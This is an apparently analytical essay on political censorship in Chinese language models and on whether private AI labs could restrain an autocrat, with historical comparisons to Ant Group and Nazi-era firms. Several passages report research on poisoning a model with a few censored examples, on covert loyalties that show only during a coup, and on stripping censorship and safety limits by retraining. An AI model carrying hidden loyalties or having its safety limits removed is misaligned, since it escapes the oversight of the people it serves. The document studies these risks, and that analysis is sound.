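Chinese models also refused 60% of requests for help with organising people, but only 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the organising requests even when the aim was to support the government. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media in 2013, where censors often left criticism of officials alone but removed posts that might bring crowds together.

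The companies seem to go further than those censors did. Their models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked three of the models to sort such requests, the models correctly labelled 95% of the criticism as involving no mobilisation. One likely reason they refuse so much is that a company risks punishment for answering too much and almost nothing for answering too little. Training data or general caution could also contribute. If fear of punishment is the main cause, private companies are suppressing more criticism than the party needs them to, including complaints it might want to hear.

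Naming China raised refusals by 62 percentage points in English but only about 20 in Chinese, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers in Chinese, which don't count as refusals. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published by the US government's NIST in December 2025, found the opposite pattern with a different measure. The model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of harmful political and non-political requests, but the difference between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant, so the study's strongest evidence is the effect of changing the place names.

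*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares how often models refuse questions about political figures. Two Russian models, GigaChat from state-owned Sber and YandexGPT from privately owned Yandex, both refused very often in Russian, so private ownership made no obvious difference. Some refusals may only mean that a model had no information about the person.

### Retraining the models abroad

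Chinese companies can't openly offer the public an uncensored chatbot at home, but people abroad can make one from their models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes what DeepSeek's R1 model learned in training from the filters on the company's servers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit with 646 sensitive prompts, gives an example of such a filter: DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. People who download R1 and run it on their own computers avoid these filters but still get the censorship the model learned in training.

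Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored even when it ran outside DeepSeek's service. Because the prompts were selected for being censored, they don't measure how often R1 censors in general, but they are useful for comparing other models. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, censored 13% of them. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored 0.3% or less. The American company Perplexity had retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and its version censored none of the 10,030.

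A newer test supports the same conclusion. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's model acknowledged the camps. The test used 152 pairs of questions but only one pair of models, and CTGT has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells custom models to businesses.

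These results should reassure people who fear that Chinese models will spread censorship wherever they are used, but most users never retrain a model. The censorship also extends beyond Chinese politics. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek hid key facts about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda.

The results are less comforting for AGI. Perplexity could list censored topics because anyone can see a refusal, but nobody could make such a list for a hidden loyalty that appeared only during a coup. Adding unwanted behaviour also takes little data. When Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and lost almost no ability in mathematics and science. Albergotti points out that people who can remove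 censorship can also remove safety limits.

### American owners and officials

American models also have political leanings. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and rated how favourable each description was. Models from different regions favoured different people, but American models also differed from each other on progressive values. These differences could come from training data or engineers' preferences, so they don't show that an owner or official intervened.

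Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, is a clearer case of an owner's influence. In 2025 Musk repeatedly complained about its answers and promised to fix them. In July, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, then removed it after Grok praised Hitler. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions and found that xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

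Officials have also applied pressure. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, citing diversity programmes as an example of the bias he wanted to remove. Companies that want government contracts therefore have a reason to guess what the president would call neutral.

Musk could change Grok but not Claude or ChatGPT, and Trump's order covers government purchases rather than what companies may tell the public. Journalists could publish embarrassing tests, and users could switch to another chatbot. In China, the same regulator oversees all the main public chatbots. If one American owner controlled the only AGI, much of this difference between the two countries would disappear, because users would have nothing to switch to.

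### Credit data and Ant Group

Chinese technology companies have resisted the state, most clearly over data that made them money. In 2018 China's central bank backed a new credit bureau, Baihang, to collect records of online loans. An industry association took a 36% stake, and eight companies, including affiliates of Ant Group and Tencent, took 8% each. Ant, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma built alongside Alibaba, held records on hundreds of millions of people. In September 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba's and Tencent's financial businesses were refusing to give Baihang their customers' loan data.

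They were probably protecting their advantage over competitors more than their customers' privacy, but for a time they withheld something that a powerful state agency wanted.

In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, Ma accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation. Ant was preparing to sell about $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to begin. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi had made the decision himself.

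Ma disappeared from public view until January 2021. That April regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. In September Ant's main consumer-credit service began sharing data with the central bank's credit database. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his voting share fell from over 50% to about 6%.

The regulators had a serious case. Banks and other investors supplied about 98% of the money that Ant lent, so Ant earned fees on loans while others carried nearly all the risk. An American or European regulator might also have wanted Ant to hold more capital. But the regulators had known about this arrangement for months and had approved the sale, so the timing suggests that the speech, or Xi's reaction to it, decided the matter.

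The party seems to have wanted Ma's obedience rather than ownership of Alibaba. Ma kept most of his fortune, and Alibaba remains a private company with some of China's best AI models. In February 2025 Xi invited him to a televised meeting with business leaders and seated him in the front row.

The two disputes suggest that a large Chinese company could resist a reasonable but fairly routine request from an agency for a year or more. But once the top leader took an interest, the company's defiance lasted ten days. A request for an AGI would probably come from the top leader.

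### Private firms in Nazi Germany

Historians can see what private companies and an autocratic government told each other confidentially only when archives open, usually after the regime has fallen. The best-documented example is Nazi Germany, which combined extreme repression with an economy that remained largely privately owned.

In *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006), the economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner use government and company records to argue that companies in Nazi Germany still decided much of what to produce and where to invest, although the state rationed raw materials and licensed many investments. Companies could often turn down projects that officials wanted, even ones related to the war. These findings challenged the view, held by many historians, that private property under the Nazis was little more than a name.

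The contracts are the most convincing part of this evidence. Companies feared that plants for synthetic fuel or weapons would be worthless once rearmament ended. Officials therefore let them choose whether the state would guarantee that a plant paid for itself, share the risk of loss, or build the plant and lease it to them. A government that could simply give orders would not have needed to offer such terms. Buchheim and Scherner argue that the regime respected contracts partly because it believed private owners ran factories more efficiently. Beijing may have a similar reason for leaving DeepSeek's founder in charge.

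Peter Hayes, a historian of the chemical company IG Farben, replied in 2009 that this account made the companies sound too free. The regime controlled imports, raw materials and the use of profits, so the investments it wanted were often the only attractive ones. Companies also knew what could happen if they resisted. In 1933 officials forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers to give up his patents and most of his company. In 1934 the government made coal producers pay for a synthetic fuel company. When steelmakers objected in 1937 to mining poor German iron ore, Hermann Göring set up a state company to do it and threatened to charge the objectors with sabotage.

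Buchheim and Scherner answered that the regime rarely used force. They are probably right, but Hayes is right that a few examples can change how everyone else behaves, as the Yukos case did in Russia. Companies could bargain over how much to invest and who bore the risk, but they could not stop Germany from rearming, and most showed little wish to.

German firms' commercial freedom did not protect the Nazi regime's victims. Companies bought Jewish-owned businesses whose owners had to sell cheaply, and used forced labourers from across occupied Europe. IG Farben chose a site next to Auschwitz for a synthetic rubber plant and built it with the labour of prisoners, thousands of whom died. The engineering firm Topf and Sons designed and built ovens for the camp's crematoria, and its engineers suggested improvements nobody had demanded. A few businessmen, such as Oskar Schindler, used their position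 to save people, but industry as a whole did not resist the persecution.

If companies could refuse, as Buchheim and Scherner found, they are more to blame for what they agreed to do. The finding is also evidence against expecting private ownership alone to restrain a dictator, because owners used their freedom to ask for better terms, which made them more efficient partners in the regime's crimes.

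The comparison with AGI is loose, because German companies supplied goods to a state that already had millions of soldiers and officials, while the owner of an AGI might supply replacements for the soldiers and officials themselves.

### Whether several private labs are better than one state lab

Even obedient companies might make an autocracy safer if there are enough of them. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable models with published weights. If a general or minister secretly gained control of one lab and used its AGI to plan a coup, the other labs would still have similarly capable systems, which the ruler or a rival faction could use to detect or resist the plot. If the state had merged the labs, the plotter would need to capture only one organisation.

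Competition also spreads skill. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes Chinese labs hiring away each other's best researchers and cutting prices, in one case at ByteDance by 99%. More than thirty provincial governments back their own favourites, sometimes against Beijing's priorities. Researchers who change labs take knowledge with them, so no faction could easily keep a method to itself. Publishing model weights spreads the models further.

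But the ruler has power over all seven labs. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the system "managed pluralism" and quotes its official slogan, that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state influences the supply of electricity, chips and trained staff, so it can favour labs that cooperate. Xi could give every lab an order on the same day, and each would fear that its rivals would comply first. The example of the facial-recognition companies suggests that many labs would compete for the work without an order.

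Published weights are a limited safeguard too. They are always older than the labs' newest systems, and an AGI would need a large data centre to do the work of an army or a ministry. A downloaded model might help dissidents write better leaflets, but they would have fewer chips than the police. Labs can also stop publishing, and Beijing plans export controls on new releases.

Rival labs can also make accidents more likely, because a price war leaves each of them less money for testing.

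Having several private labs therefore protects an autocrat from his subordinates much more than it protects his subjects from him. This still has some value for everyone, because a small group with an AGI secretly loyal to it could stage a coup and install a worse ruler who was harder to remove. The protection would be most valuable when an old or sick leader was losing control and his possible successors had allies in different labs. Those successors might have to share power, as the members of the Politburo did in Stalin's last years, but they might also fight.

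On this evidence, private labs in an autocracy are independent enough to be worth keeping private, but they can't be relied on to restrain the ruler. A ruler who merged them would lose some efficiency and remove the last obstacle to one faction controlling every system. If he leaves them private, he has competing suppliers who argue over price and may stall an ordinary ministry for a year or two. None of the companies in these cases kept a dictator from something he badly wanted, and a dictator is likely to want AGI badly.
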